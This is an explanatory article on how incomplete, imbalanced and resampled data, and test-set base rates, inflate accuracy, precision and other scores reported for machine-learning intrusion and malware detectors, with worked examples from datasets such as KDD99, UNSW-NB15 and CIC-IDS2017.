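# Misleading Accuracy from Incomplete, Unbalanced and Synthetic Data in Security Machine Learning

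## Security detectors, their data and their scores

A security detector is a program that decides whether a record of computer activity is malicious. The record may be a network connection, file, app, payment, piece of source code or email. Older detectors use signatures, which are hand-written rules that describe known attacks. A signature cannot match an attack that nobody has described yet, so researchers have turned to machine learning, which trains a model on labelled examples to tell malicious records from benign ones. Below, "detector" means such a model.

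*An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) lists many studies that report accuracy above 99% on public datasets, including one whose decision tree scored 100%. Yet organisations often discover real intrusions only after weeks or months. Part of the gap between these scores and real-world detection comes from how researchers prepare their data. Security data are incomplete and contain few attacks, so researchers correct for these problems before training, and some corrections raise the score without making the detector better at detecting attacks.

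### From traffic to a score

For example, a detector that watches a company's network may use a sensor at the gateway to copy the packets that pass through. A program such as CICFlowMeter then groups the packets into network flows. A flow summarizes one connection between two machines by recording its duration, the number of packets sent each way, their sizes, their flags and the time between them. Each flow becomes a row in a table, and each measure becomes a column, or feature.

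The table also needs a column of labels, with "benign" or the name of an attack in each row. Labeling is fairly easy on a laboratory network, because the researchers launched the attacks themselves and know which machines they used and when. On a live network, an analyst has to work out the labels.

The researchers then divide the rows into training, validation and test sets. They train the model on the training set and use the validation set to choose settings, such as the number of trees in a random forest (a model that combines the votes of many decision trees). They keep the test set aside and score the finished detector on it. The test set represents new traffic, so if information from it reaches the model during development, which is called data leakage, the score comes out too high. Instead of one fixed division, many studies use cross-validation, in which they cut the data into, say,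 ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and rotate until every part has served as the test set.

Campos finds that intrusion-detection studies often shuffle the rows before splitting them 70/30 or 80/20 into training and test sets. This is risky with flows because one attack campaign, such as a program that tries thousands of passwords against a login service, produces many nearly identical flows. Shuffling puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set, so the detector can score well by memorizing the training flows.

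For each flow, the trained detector returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Some users also want to read the score as a probability, which works only if the detector is well calibrated. For example, about 70% of the flows that receive a score of 0.7 should be attacks.

### What the scores measure

Suppose a test set of 1,000 flows contains 50 attacks, and the detector gives these results at its chosen threshold. This kind of table is called a confusion matrix.

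| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 attacks | 40 (true positives, TP) | 10 (false negatives, FN) |
| 950 benign flows | 19 (false positives, FP) | 931 (true negatives, TN) |

The usual measures all come from these four numbers.

| Measure | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all flows labelled correctly | (TP + TN) / all | 0.971 |
| Recall, or true-positive rate: share of attacks flagged | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 |
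| False-positive rate: share of benign flows flagged | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.02 |
| Precision: share of alarms that are real attacks | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.68 |
| F1: harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.73 |
| Balanced accuracy: mean of recall and the share of benign flows left alone | (recall + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2 | 0.89 |

Accuracy is a poor guide when the test data contain 950 benign flows and 50 attacks. A detector that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 0.95, a recall of zero and a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Unlike recall and the false-positive rate, precision depends on the ratio of benign flows to attacks in the test data.

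All of this holds for one threshold. Moving the threshold changes the matrix, as in these three settings of the same detector:

| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Benign flows flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 25 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.93 |
| Middle | 40 | 19 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| Low | 45 | 95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate over all thresholds, and ROC-AUC is the area under it. This area equals the chance that a randomly picked attack scores higher than a randomly picked benign flow, so random guessing scores 0.5. Joining the three points above to the corners of the plot with straight lines gives an area of about 0.94. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and the area under it is PR-AUC. Random guessing scores the share of attacks in the data, here 0.05. Weighting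 each gain in recall by the precision reached at that setting gives about 0.70 for the three settings and a final one that flags everything. Scores of 0.97, 0.94, 0.89, 0.73 and 0.70 are therefore all correct for the same detector, and a paper can report any of them in its abstract. Campos prefers precision, recall, F1, balanced accuracy and PR-AUC to accuracy and ROC-AUC where attacks are rare.

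When a detector also has to name the type of attack, each type has its own recall and F1. A macro average is the mean over the types, so a type with 30 flows counts as much as one with 300,000. A weighted average counts each type in proportion to its number of flows, so a detector can miss a rare attack entirely and the average will barely drop.

### Why the data have gaps and few attacks

Malicious connections are a tiny share of network traffic, and recordings of them are hard to obtain. Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025), in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, reviewed 89 public datasets and traced most of their faults to the nature of the field. Captures from real networks contain addresses and message contents, so their owners seldom share them, and removing the sensitive parts also removes much of what a detector could use. Large networks carry too much traffic to record in full, so operators may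 keep only a sample, which leaves incomplete flows. Sensors also drop packets or go offline, and a feature that one program records may be missing from another's output.

Security data is expensive to label because few people can do it. Anyone can label pictures of cats and dogs, but even experts struggle to label network traffic, and detection tools contradict one another. An infected machine also sends many harmless messages, so labelling all its traffic as malicious would be wrong.

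Most public datasets therefore come from a testbed, a small network on which researchers act as both the users and the attackers. This solves the privacy and labelling problems, but the traffic is simpler than on real networks. Other branches of security face the same shortage. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia et al., 2025) describes Android malware as an exception because large, dated collections of apps exist, though it also lacks a standard benchmark.

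### Three repairs

Researchers have three ways to deal with such a table, and each enters the pipeline at a different point.

Researchers usually delete data first, dropping rows with missing values, duplicates, rows with doubtful labels, or columns with too many blanks. They tend to do this before splitting the data, so it changes the test set as well as the training set, and the test set may lose the records that a deployed detector would have to judge. Undersampling also deletes data, discarding benign rows to balance the classes, and should be applied only to the training set.

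Imputation fills in each missing value with an estimate, such as the column's average or a value that a second model predicts from the other columns. It has to happen before training because many models cannot accept missing values. The estimates should be based only on the training set, and the deployed detector needs to use the same procedure.

Expanding a dataset adds rows, nearly always attacks. The simplest way is to copy existing ones. SMOTE, a popular method, creates a new example on the line between two similar examples of the rare class. Generative models can produce whole records. Expansion should happen after the data is divided into training and test sets, and only in the training set. Goldschmidt and Chudá recommend that training data be roughly balanced and that test data keep real-world proportions.

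### The datasets that recur

Five public collections of network traffic supply much of the evidence on these repairs.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDD99 (1999) | 4.8 million | 41 | benign and four groups of attacks |
| NSL-KDD (revision of KDD99) | 148,517 | 41 | as KDD99 |
| UNSW-NB15 (2015) | 2.5 million | 48 | 10 |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 2.8 million | 78 | 15 |
| CIC-IDS2018 | 16 million | 79 | 15 |

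KDD99 is derived from about nine weeks of traffic that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory recorded on a simulated air force network. According to *Data-Driven Network Intrusion Detection* (2020), a single flooding attack makes up about 57% of the records and normal traffic only about 20%, whereas normal traffic outnumbers attacks on a working network. The simulation also left artefacts in the original recordings. Fraunhofer FKIE's *KDD Cup 1999* page notes that one field in the packet header, the time-to-live counter, was often enough to identify the attacks.

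Tavallaee, Lu and colleagues found another fault in KDD Cup 99, its huge number of redundant records. *Intrusion Detection Systems Using Support Vector Machines on the KDDCUP'99 and NSL-KDD* (2022) reports that about 78% of the training records and 75% of the test records are duplicates. NSL-KDD removes the duplicates, but its attacks are still those of the 1990s. *UNAD+* (2026) gives its size as 125,973 training and 22,544 test records.

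UNSW-NB15, from the University of New South Wales, has about seven benign flows for every attack. The other two datasets come from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity. CIC-IDS2017 covers five days on a testbed. CIC-IDS2018 (in full, CSE-CIC-IDS2018) was a joint project with Canada's Communications Security Establishment and covers ten days. *ST-GAT* (2026) describes its setup as 50 machines attacking an organisation of 420 machines and 30 servers. In both datasets, CICFlowMeter split some connections in the wrong place, and some flows are mislabelled. Campos therefore also used a corrected version of the 2017 data. A detector can score well on any of the five datasets by learning patterns specific to its testbed.

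### How common the problems are

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020; published at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2022) contains the best-known count of methodological errors in the field. It covers 30 papers from the previous ten years of the four leading security conferences, on subjects from malware and network intrusion to online scams. Two reviewers independently read each paper, marked each of ten pitfalls as present, partly present, not present or unclear from the text, and noted whether the paper discussed the problem. A third reviewer helped settle disputes, and papers were given the benefit of the doubt. Agreement before disputes were settled was high (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.832, where 1 is perfect and values above 0.8 count as reliable).

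The shares of papers in which a pitfall was fully present come from the 2024 reprint, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues).

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Fully present |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent the real problem | 60% |
| Label inaccuracy | Labels are wrong or unstable | 10% |
| Data snooping | The model learns from information it would not have in practice | 57% |
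| Spurious correlations | The model relies on artefacts unrelated to security | 20% |
| Biased parameter selection | Settings depend on the test set | 10% |
| Inappropriate baseline | No comparison with simpler or existing methods | 20% |
| Inappropriate measures | The score does not fit the use, for example with rare attacks | 33% |
| Base rate fallacy | The reading of the score ignores how rare attacks are | 10% |
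| Lab-only evaluation | No discussion of practical limits | 47% |
| Inappropriate threat model | No account of attacks on the model itself | 17% |

With partial cases included, sampling bias affected 90% of the papers and data snooping 73%. Every paper had at least three pitfalls, and only 22% of the instances were discussed in the text. Arp and colleagues also wrote to 135 of the papers' authors. The 49 who replied, from 13 of the 30 papers, admitted to an average of 2.77 pitfalls each, and 44% neither agreed nor disagreed that data snooping is easy to avoid.

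All three repairs can lead to the two most common pitfalls. Arp and colleagues' definition of data snooping includes removing outliers using statistics from the whole dataset, and synthetic data can cause sampling bias. The study did not count imputation or oversampling separately, so 73% is not the share of papers with a faulty repair. It lists expansion with synthetic data among the remedies for sampling bias, but warns against mixing incompatible sources. Its sample is small and hand-picked. The presence of a pitfall also does not show how much it changed the score, which the study tested separately in four case studies, one on Android malware.

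Newer counts use different categories and cover different kinds of papers, so they cannot show whether practice has improved. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) covers all 72 papers on large language models and security that leading security and software-engineering conferences published in 2023 and 2024. Data leakage was present in 20.8% of them and present or likely in 65.2%. The second figure consists largely of cases where the test data was public before the model's training ended, so nobody outside the company that trained the model can check whether it was in the training data. Ten papers trained a model on text generated by other language models, which is 13.9% of all 72 papers but 22% of the 45 that trained a model. None of the ten discussed the risk of doing so.

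McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 on reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error in a simulated environment. On average, each paper had 5.8 of the eleven pitfalls they checked for, and every paper had at least two. For Android malware, Chow and colleagues report that 95% of the datasets they surveyed violate three or more of their recommendations, and that none comes with a justification for its size. Several of those recommendations first appeared in their paper, so the makers of the older datasets could not have known about them.

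## How the share of attacks in the test data changes the score

A detector that never raises an alarm had 95% accuracy in the earlier example, and its accuracy rises to 99.9% when one record in 1,000 is an attack. At that share, a detector that flags 99% of the attacks and 1% of the benign records is far more useful but has only 99.0% accuracy. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) describe a real case in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*. On the mammography data that motivated SMOTE, a decision tree reached about 97% accuracy, while always predicting the common class gives 97.68%.

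Recall and F1 are zero for a detector that never raises an alert, so they expose this failure. But precision and F1 rise as attacks become more common in the test data, so a test set with a larger share of attacks than the detector will face in practice makes it look better than it is.

### Precision at different base rates

Let r be recall, f the false-positive rate and π the share of attacks. Of N records, πN are attacks, and the detector flags rπN of them. The other (1 − π)N records are benign, and it flags f(1 − π)N of those by mistake. N cancels in the ratio of correct alarms to all alarms, which leaves:

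precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks (r = 99%) and flags 1% of benign records (f = 1%). On a test set of 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign records, it raises 990 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so its precision is 99%. At one attack per 1,000 records, a million records contain 1,000 attacks. The detector then raises 990 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so its precision is about 9%. At one attack per 100,000 records, a million records contain 10 attacks. The detector raises about 10 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones, so its precision is about 0.1%.

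It is hard to say which of these base rates is realistic. In *Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification*, Haluška, Brabec and Komárek (2023) put the share of the attacks that matter in security problems at 1 in 100,000 and lower. Researchers at the University of West Florida quote a trade-press estimate that 1–3% of internet traffic is malicious. At 2%, the detector above would have a precision of 67%. The two figures probably count different things. Haluška and colleagues, who worked at Cisco, note that malicious advertising and tracking are much more common than remote-access trojans or ransomware, so the base rate for a detector of anything malicious is much higher than for a ransomware detector on the same network. The base rate can also differ depending on whether packets, flows or machines are counted.

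Haluška and colleagues credit Stefan Axelsson with first raising this problem in security, in 2000. Axelsson's paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, describes a hypothetical system that writes a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records, so π is 20 in a million, or 1 in 50,000. Even at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that flags all 20 of those records also raises about ten false alarms a day, so only 66% of its alarms are real. If recall drops to 70%, that share falls to 58%. With full recall but the 1% false-positive rate used above, it would be 0.2%.

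Rearranging the formula shows that f has to be about as small as rπ for half of the alarms to be real. If one in 100,000 records is an attack, the detector can therefore raise only about one false alarm per 100,000 benign records.

Using a dataset with its original class mix does not solve the problem, because public datasets contain far more attacks than networks do. Haluška and colleagues kept the original mix in all their test sets, and their six security datasets still ranged from 2.6 to 41 benign records per malicious one. The same detector, with r = 99% and f = 1%, would have these precisions:

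| Test data | Share of attacks | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| KDD99 | about 80% | 99.7% |
| Balanced test set | 50% | 99% |
| UNSW-NB15, full version | 12.6% | 93% |
| CIC-IDS2017, as Haluška and colleagues used it | 2.4% | 71% |
| One attack per 1,000 records | 0.1% | 9% |
| One attack per 100,000 records | 0.001% | 0.1% |

Versions of the same dataset can have different shares of attacks. The full UNSW-NB15 has about 7 benign flows per attack, but the version in the Cisco benchmark has nearly 18.

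### Undersampling before or after the split

Researchers also deliberately change the share of attacks in their data. Bagui, Mink and colleagues (2023), the West Florida team, compared two ways of doing this in *Resampling Imbalanced Network Intrusion Datasets to Identify Rare Attacks*. They trained random forests to separate one rare kind of attack at a time from benign traffic. The attacks were worms, shellcode and backdoors from UNSW-NB15, and credential access and privilege escalation from the newer UWF-ZeekData22. They randomly removed half of the benign records and created extra attacks with Borderline-SMOTE, a variant of SMOTE that works from the rare examples closest to the other class. They tested ten oversampling ratios, running each ten times.

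In one design the team undersampled the data, split it 70/30 into training and test sets, and then oversampled. In the other they split first, then oversampled, then undersampled. Both splits were stratified, so the training and test sets had the same class mix. The team found similar accuracy for both designs but higher precision, recall and other scores with undersampling before the split. They concluded that this order gives better classification.

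The order of resampling and splitting also determines what the test set contains. UNSW-NB15 has 174 worm records and 2,218,761 benign ones. Resampling before the split changes that ratio in the test set, while resampling after it should change only the training data.

| Design | Worms in test set | Benign flows in test set | Share of worms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undersampling before the split | 52 | 332,814 | 1 in 6,400 |
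| Undersampling after the split | 52 | 665,628 | 1 in 12,800 |

So the design that scored higher had an easier test, with half as many chances to raise a false alarm. With undersampling before the split, the published results for worms, averaged over the ten oversampling ratios, were a precision of 0.816, a recall of 0.817 and an F1 of 0.813. That corresponds to about 42 worms found and 10 false alarms. On the full set of benign flows, the same detectors would raise about 19 false alarms, for a precision of 0.69 and an F1 of 0.75. Precision would therefore differ by 13 points even if the two designs produced equally good detectors.

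In general, halving the benign records turns a precision of P into 2P / (1 + P). This raises precision by at most about 17 points, when P is about 0.41, so it cannot fully explain a larger gain. Bagui and colleagues do not convert their results to a common class mix, so their comparison does not show how much of the gain in precision is real.

Removing benign test records cannot raise recall, so the reported gain in recall could come from the training data, which also differed. In a follow-up, *Resampling to Classify Rare Attack Tactics in UWF-ZeekData22* (2024), the team defines 10% oversampling as adding attacks until they equal 10% of the majority class. If the 2023 study used the same definition, a ratio of 0.1 meant one attack per ten benign records when undersampling came first, but one per five when undersampling came last and halved the benign records. Results at the same ratio would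 then come from different training mixes, which may also be why the team found that undersampling last needs less oversampling.

Chance could also explain the difference between the two designs. With 52 worms in the test set, the sampling error of recall in a single run is about 5 points. The two attack tactics from UWF-ZeekData22 are much rarer. The percentages in the 2024 paper imply 31 records of credential access and 13 of privilege escalation, so a test set would contain about nine and four of them, respectively. Finding one more privilege escalation raises recall by 25 points, and the standard deviation of recall across runs was about 24 points. The team tested differences between oversampling ratios for statistical significance, but not the difference between the two designs. They also ran the designs on different computers with different software versions.

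Their explanation does not fit the result either. They attribute the higher scores to splitting before undersampling, which preserves the real ratio of attacks to benign traffic, but that design scored lower. A fair comparison would score both sets of detectors on the same untouched test set.

Undersampling before the split is a milder error than oversampling before it, because it puts no copies or blends of test records into the training data. Its effect on the score is also easy to correct by calculation if the researchers report how many records they removed. Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of published applications of SMOTE resample the whole dataset before splitting it.

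### Which scores move with the class mix

The detector from the previous section flagged 40 of 50 attacks and 19 of 950 benign flows at its middle threshold. Here are its scores if only the share of attacks changes. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which some papers prefer for unbalanced data, is the correlation between the true labels and the alarms.

| Score | 50% attacks | 5% attacks | 0.1% attacks |
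|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False-positive rate | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| ROC-AUC | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Precision | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| F1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| PR-AUC | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.11 |

Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated from only one class, so the share of attacks in the test data does not affect them. Balanced accuracy and ROC-AUC combine these two rates without weighting them by class size, so they do not change either. All the other scores use counts from both classes, so they do change. In this example, as attacks become rarer, precision falls while accuracy rises toward 0.98, the share of benign flows that the detector does not flag.

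The PR-AUC of random guessing also depends on the share of attacks in the test set. A PR-AUC of 0.11 is over 100 times better than guessing when 0.1% of flows are attacks, while 0.60 is barely better than guessing on a balanced test set. PR-AUC is a good measure for comparing detectors on the same test set, but its values therefore can't be meaningfully compared across test sets with different shares of attacks.

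ROC-AUC does not depend on the share of attacks in the test data, but it can still be misleading. In *Detecting web attacks using random undersampling and ensemble learners*, undersampling the benign class to the size of the attack class raised ROC-AUC from 0.63 to 0.93 but cut PR-AUC from 0.32 to 0.09. Random guessing on a balanced test set would give a PR-AUC of 0.5, so a value of 0.09 means that attacks were still rare in the test data and that undersampling had changed the detector. The detector now ranked most attacks above most benign flows, but the top of its ranking, where the alarms come from, held a smaller share of attacks. ROC-AUC gives most of its weight to false-positive rates too high for analysts to handle. PR-AUC was highest, at 0.38, with milder undersampling that left 99 benign flows per attack.

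### Converting a score to another base rate

The formula for precision is easier to convert when written as a ratio of correct to false alarms:

correct alarms / false alarms = (r / f) × π / (1 − π)

The ratio of correct to false alarms equals the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, multiplied by the ratio of attacks to benign records. Only the last factor depends on the class mix. Readers can therefore convert a reported precision to another base rate by turning it into a ratio of correct to false alarms, dividing by the old ratio of attacks to benign records and multiplying by the new one.

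Suppose a paper reports 95% precision and 95% recall on a balanced test set. This means 19 correct alarms for every false one and a false-positive rate of 5%. If only one record in 1,000 is an attack, there are 999 benign records per attack instead of one, so the ratio of correct to false alarms falls from 19 to 19/999, or about 0.019, and precision falls to 1.9%. Recall stays at 95%, so F1 falls from 0.95 to 0.04. At that share of attacks, analysts on a network with a million flows a day would face about 50,000 false alarms and 950 real ones daily.

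Accuracy on a balanced test set is not enough to determine a detector's precision when attacks are rare. A detector with 95% accuracy on such a set could find every attack and flag 10% of benign records, or it could find 90% of attacks and flag no benign records. If one record in 1,000 is an attack, precision would be about 1% in the first case and 100% in the second.

Anyone with the confusion matrix can convert every score to a different share of attacks by multiplying the benign row by a constant. The matrix with 50 attacks and 950 benign flows needs 49,950 benign flows to represent one attack per 1,000 flows, so the constant is about 52.6. The 19 false alarms become 999, and precision becomes 40/1,039, or 3.9%. Weighting each benign test record by the same constant at every threshold converts PR-AUC.

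Predicted probabilities need the same correction. If a detector is well calibrated on balanced data and gives a flow a score of 0.9, the odds in that data are 9 to 1 that the flow is an attack. If only one flow in 1,000 is an attack, the odds fall to 9 to 999, and the score should be about 0.009.

The conversion keeps the original threshold, which is rarely the one an operator would want. In the example from the previous section, at one attack per 1,000, the middle threshold gives a precision of 4%. The high threshold gives 19% but misses half the attacks. An operator can't choose between thresholds like these if a paper reports only one, chosen on balanced data.

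Conversion also magnifies sampling error. The 19% precision is based on two false alarms among 950 benign flows. A 95% confidence interval for that false-positive rate runs from about 0.03% to 0.76%, so the precision could be anywhere from 6% to 66%. Even if a detector raises no false alarms on n benign records, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the same confidence level. Showing that a detector meets Axelsson's false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 benign records with no false alarms, and more if many of them are near-duplicates. A balanced test set with a few hundred attacks has only a few hundred benign records, which is far too few.

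### When the conversion fails

The calculation assumes that r and f stay the same when the share of attacks changes. That is true if the benign records and the attacks in the test set are each a random sample of those met in use. Otherwise the rates change too.

The false-positive rate f is an average over kinds of benign traffic. Suppose a detector flags 0.1% of ordinary browsing and 30% of nightly backups, because backups look like data theft. On a test set with no backups, f is 0.1%. On a network where backups are 1% of benign flows, f is about 0.4%, and the detector raises about four times as many false alarms as the conversion predicts. A testbed whose simulated users never run backups would not reveal this, even if its makers set the class mix carefully.

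Undersampling can cause the same problem if it is not random. Haluška and colleagues describe several methods that choose benign records by their position relative to the attacks. They applied these methods only to training data, but using them on a test set would distort f. Edited Nearest Neighbours deletes benign records whose closest neighbours are mostly attacks. These are the benign records a detector is most likely to flag, so f would be too low. One version of Near Miss keeps the benign records closest to attacks, so f would be too high. Cluster Centroids replaces groups of benign records with their averages, so f would be measured on records that never existed. With random undersampling, as in the West Florida study, f stays the same on average and the conversion works.

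Recall is likewise an average over kinds of attack, weighted by how often each occurs in the test set. Recall on KDD99 depends mostly on whether the detector finds the one type of flood attack that makes up most of the dataset. Suppose a detector finds 99.9% of flood records and 20% of password-guessing records. If floods are 95% of the attack records and password guessing the rest, its recall is 96%. On a network where the two are equally common, its recall is 60%. Changing π in the formula does not correct for this. The remedy is to report recall for each kind of attack and, where the mix expected in use is known, to weight these figures by it.

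### What a balanced test set is good for

A balanced test set is an efficient way to measure recall. If one record in 1,000 is an attack, an analyst who labels 1,000 random records will find about one attack, which is far too few to estimate recall. With 500 attacks and 500 benign records, the same effort measures a recall of 80% to within about 3.5 percentage points. Balancing helps most with rare kinds of attack, because a tester can include every available example. This works only if the test attacks are real and separate from the training data.

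Balanced test sets also work for comparing detectors on measures that do not depend on the share of attacks, such as recall and false-positive rate, if they have enough benign records to measure the false-positive rates that matter. A detector with higher recall and a lower false-positive rate than another has higher precision at every share of attacks.

When one detector has the better recall and another has the better false-positive rate, the share of attacks in the test set can change which one has the higher F1. Suppose detector A has a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and detector B has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. On a balanced test set, A has an F1 of 0.99 and B has 0.89. At one attack per 1,000 records, A's precision is 9% and B's is 62%, and F1 is 0.17 for A and 0.70 for B. A researcher who used the balanced test set to choose between them would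 pick A, which would give analysts 20 times as many false alarms as B. Rules for testing Android malware detectors therefore include using a realistic share of malware in the test set.

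## Why values and labels are missing, and what deleting records does

Converting a score to another base rate works only if the test records are a random sample of the records the model will process in use. Deleting every record with a blank field may make the sample non-random. The harm depends on how many records researchers delete and why the fields were blank.

### Three reasons for a blank

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin sorted the causes of missing values into three mechanisms, and his terms are still standard. *Active Feature Acquisition with Incomplete Training Data* (Rezvan, Schütz and colleagues, 2026) defines the three mechanisms formally. Let x be the values a record would have if nothing were missing, y its label, and m a row of ones and zeros that marks which values are missing.

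| Mechanism | Definition | Security example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | p(m given x, y) = p(m): blanks are unrelated to the record | A disk fault destroys 1% of log entries, whatever they contain |
| Missing at random | p(m given x, y) = p(m given the visible part of x): blanks depend only on values that the record still shows | A sensor can't read web addresses in encrypted connections, and another column shows which connections are encrypted |
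| Missing not at random | Blanks depend on the missing values themselves | Malware switches off the log that would have recorded it |

The term "missing at random" is misleading because the blanks can follow a strict rule, as they do in the encryption example. Values are also missing "completely at random" less often than they seem to be. For example, a sensor that loses packets when it is overloaded loses more during a flood attack, so its gaps are related to the label.

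Values are "missing at random" if they resemble the visible values in otherwise similar records. A table of data cannot in general show whether its blanks are missing at random, because checking requires the hidden values. Suppose a company checks whether the antivirus program on each of its 1,000 machines found a threat last week. Sixty machines report yes, 740 report no and 200 send nothing. If network faults stopped the 200 from reporting, about 15 of them had a threat, the same 7.5% as among the others. If malware stopped most of them, perhaps 150 did. The company's infection rate is 7.5% in the first case and 21% in the second, but the table is identical. Comparing machines of the same age or in the same office does not help, because within each group the machines that sent nothing may still differ from those that reported.

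The table can sometimes rule out "completely at random", for example if most of the silent machines are in one office. To learn more about why the values are missing, the company needs outside evidence, such as an inspection of some silent machines, or an extra assumption. *Are labels informative in semi-supervised learning?* (Sportisse, Schmutz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a statistical test for labels that are missing not at random. The test assumes that the labelled and unlabelled members of a class look alike.

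### Undefined flow rates

CICFlowMeter divides a flow's byte and packet counts by its duration to calculate bytes per second and packets per second. If all the packets have the same timestamp, the duration is zero. Computers return "Infinity" when they divide a positive number by zero and "NaN" (not a number) when they divide zero by zero, and many learning algorithms accept neither.

Ahmim, Maglaras and colleagues (2018), in *A Novel Hierarchical Intrusion Detection System*, deleted every CIC-IDS2017 flow with an undefined or infinite packet rate. This removed 2,867 of 2,830,743 flows, or 0.1%. Their counts before and after show which classes lost flows:

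| Class | Flows | Deleted | Share deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 2,273,097 | 1,777 | 0.08% |
| DoS Hulk (a flood of web requests) | 231,073 | 949 | 0.41% |
| Port scan | 158,930 | 126 | 0.08% |
| Bot | 1,966 | 10 | 0.51% |
| All other attacks | 165,677 | 5 | 0.003% |

In Rubin's terms these blanks are missing at random, since the duration column fully explains them. Attacks are 2.5 times as likely as benign flows to have an undefined rate, but a blank is still only weak evidence of an attack. A rule that raised an alarm on every undefined rate would catch 0.2% of attacks, with a precision of 38%. Deleting these records also does little harm. Even if a detector would have missed every deleted Hulk flow, counting those flows would lower its recall on Hulk by at most 0.4 points.

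Replacing the undefined rate with zero would be worse, because a flow that starts and ends within one clock tick is among the fastest in the data, and a zero would make it look idle. Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2019) write in *Building an Efficient Intrusion Detection System* that they replaced missing values with zeroes, but they probably deleted the undefined rates and used zeroes for other gaps. They list 230,124 Hulk flows, exactly the number left after Ahmim and colleagues' deletion.

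Other studies treat the same flows differently. *A Calibrated and Explainable Bimodal Machine Learning Framework for Hybrid Intrusion Detection* (2026) replaces missing and infinite values with the column's median, which gives an extremely fast flow a typical speed. *Hybrid CNN-LSTM Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Prevention* (2026), which uses CIC-IDS2018, describes both deleting rows with infinite values and replacing those values with the median, although no infinite values would be left after the deletion. *ST-GAT* deletes the affected rows of CIC-IDS2018 and then the two rate columns. Deleting the columns first could have kept any flow whose only fault was its rate. Dropping the rate columns loses little information if the durations and the packet and byte counts remain, because the rates are calculated from them.

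The number of blanks also depends on the software that turns packets into flows. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (Pekar and Jozsa, 2024) compared five tables made from the same CIC-IDS2017 recordings. The original has 1,358 flows with NaN values. WTMC-2021, a corrected version, has 735, while a later correction, CRiSIS-2022, has 43,407. Two tables that Pekar and Jozsa made with a different program, NFStream, have none. In CRiSIS-2022, 33,287 of the incomplete flows fall on one day, so deleting them removes 9% of that day's traffic. A detector that learned from the blanks could lose that signal after a software update. *Network Intrusion Detection* (Rosay, Cheval and colleagues) found that the version of the tool that made the original tables is not available, so nobody can trace the original blanks to their exact cause.

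### Blanks that mean "not applicable"

Some values are missing because they can't exist. For example, a connection that uses UDP instead of TCP has no TCP window size. Datasets often mark these cases with a number such as −1, which a model treats as a measurement. Pekar and Jozsa's counts of negative values in the original CIC-IDS2017 add up to about 1.4 million flows, half of the dataset. Some are errors, such as negative durations, but many are probably placeholders, so deleting every row with a negative number would remove whole kinds of traffic. *What Does Normal Even Mean?* (2025) deletes rows only for negative values in five features that can't be negative, including duration and header length.

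UNSW-NB15 has the same problem in its attack-category column. A blank there probably means "benign", since a benign flow has no attack to name, and researchers can check this against the separate column that marks each flow as benign or malicious. If blanks do mean "benign", the routine step of deleting all rows with blanks would remove the 2.2 million benign flows and leave only attacks. Campos instead corrected the missing values and standardised the placeholders before using the full dataset.

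Security ratings are an example of how much information such blanks can hold. A rating company scans an organisation from outside and gives it a score. Hanad, Acheli and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings*, trained a model to predict one rating company's 0–100 score for email security from 40 checks. A check of a particular email safeguard is blank if the organisation does not use it. Their data contained 5,188 distinct sets of results, and they kept each organisation's records on one side of the train–test split.

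| Information given to the model | Average error on the test set (points) |
|---|---|
| Results of the checks | 1.46 |
| Which checks apply | 4.64 |
| Both | 0.78 |

Telling the model which checks apply nearly halved its error, although this information alone predicted the score poorly. The model's task was to imitate a scoring formula, not to detect attacks, so the gain for a detector could be larger or smaller.

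### When a blank gives away the label

If attack records have more or fewer missing values than benign records, a detector can use the gaps to tell them apart. Statisticians call this informative missingness. It is a real signal if the cause of the gaps will also be present when the detector is deployed. For example, malware that switches off logging will also do so on a customer's machine, so a detector should treat missing logs as suspicious.

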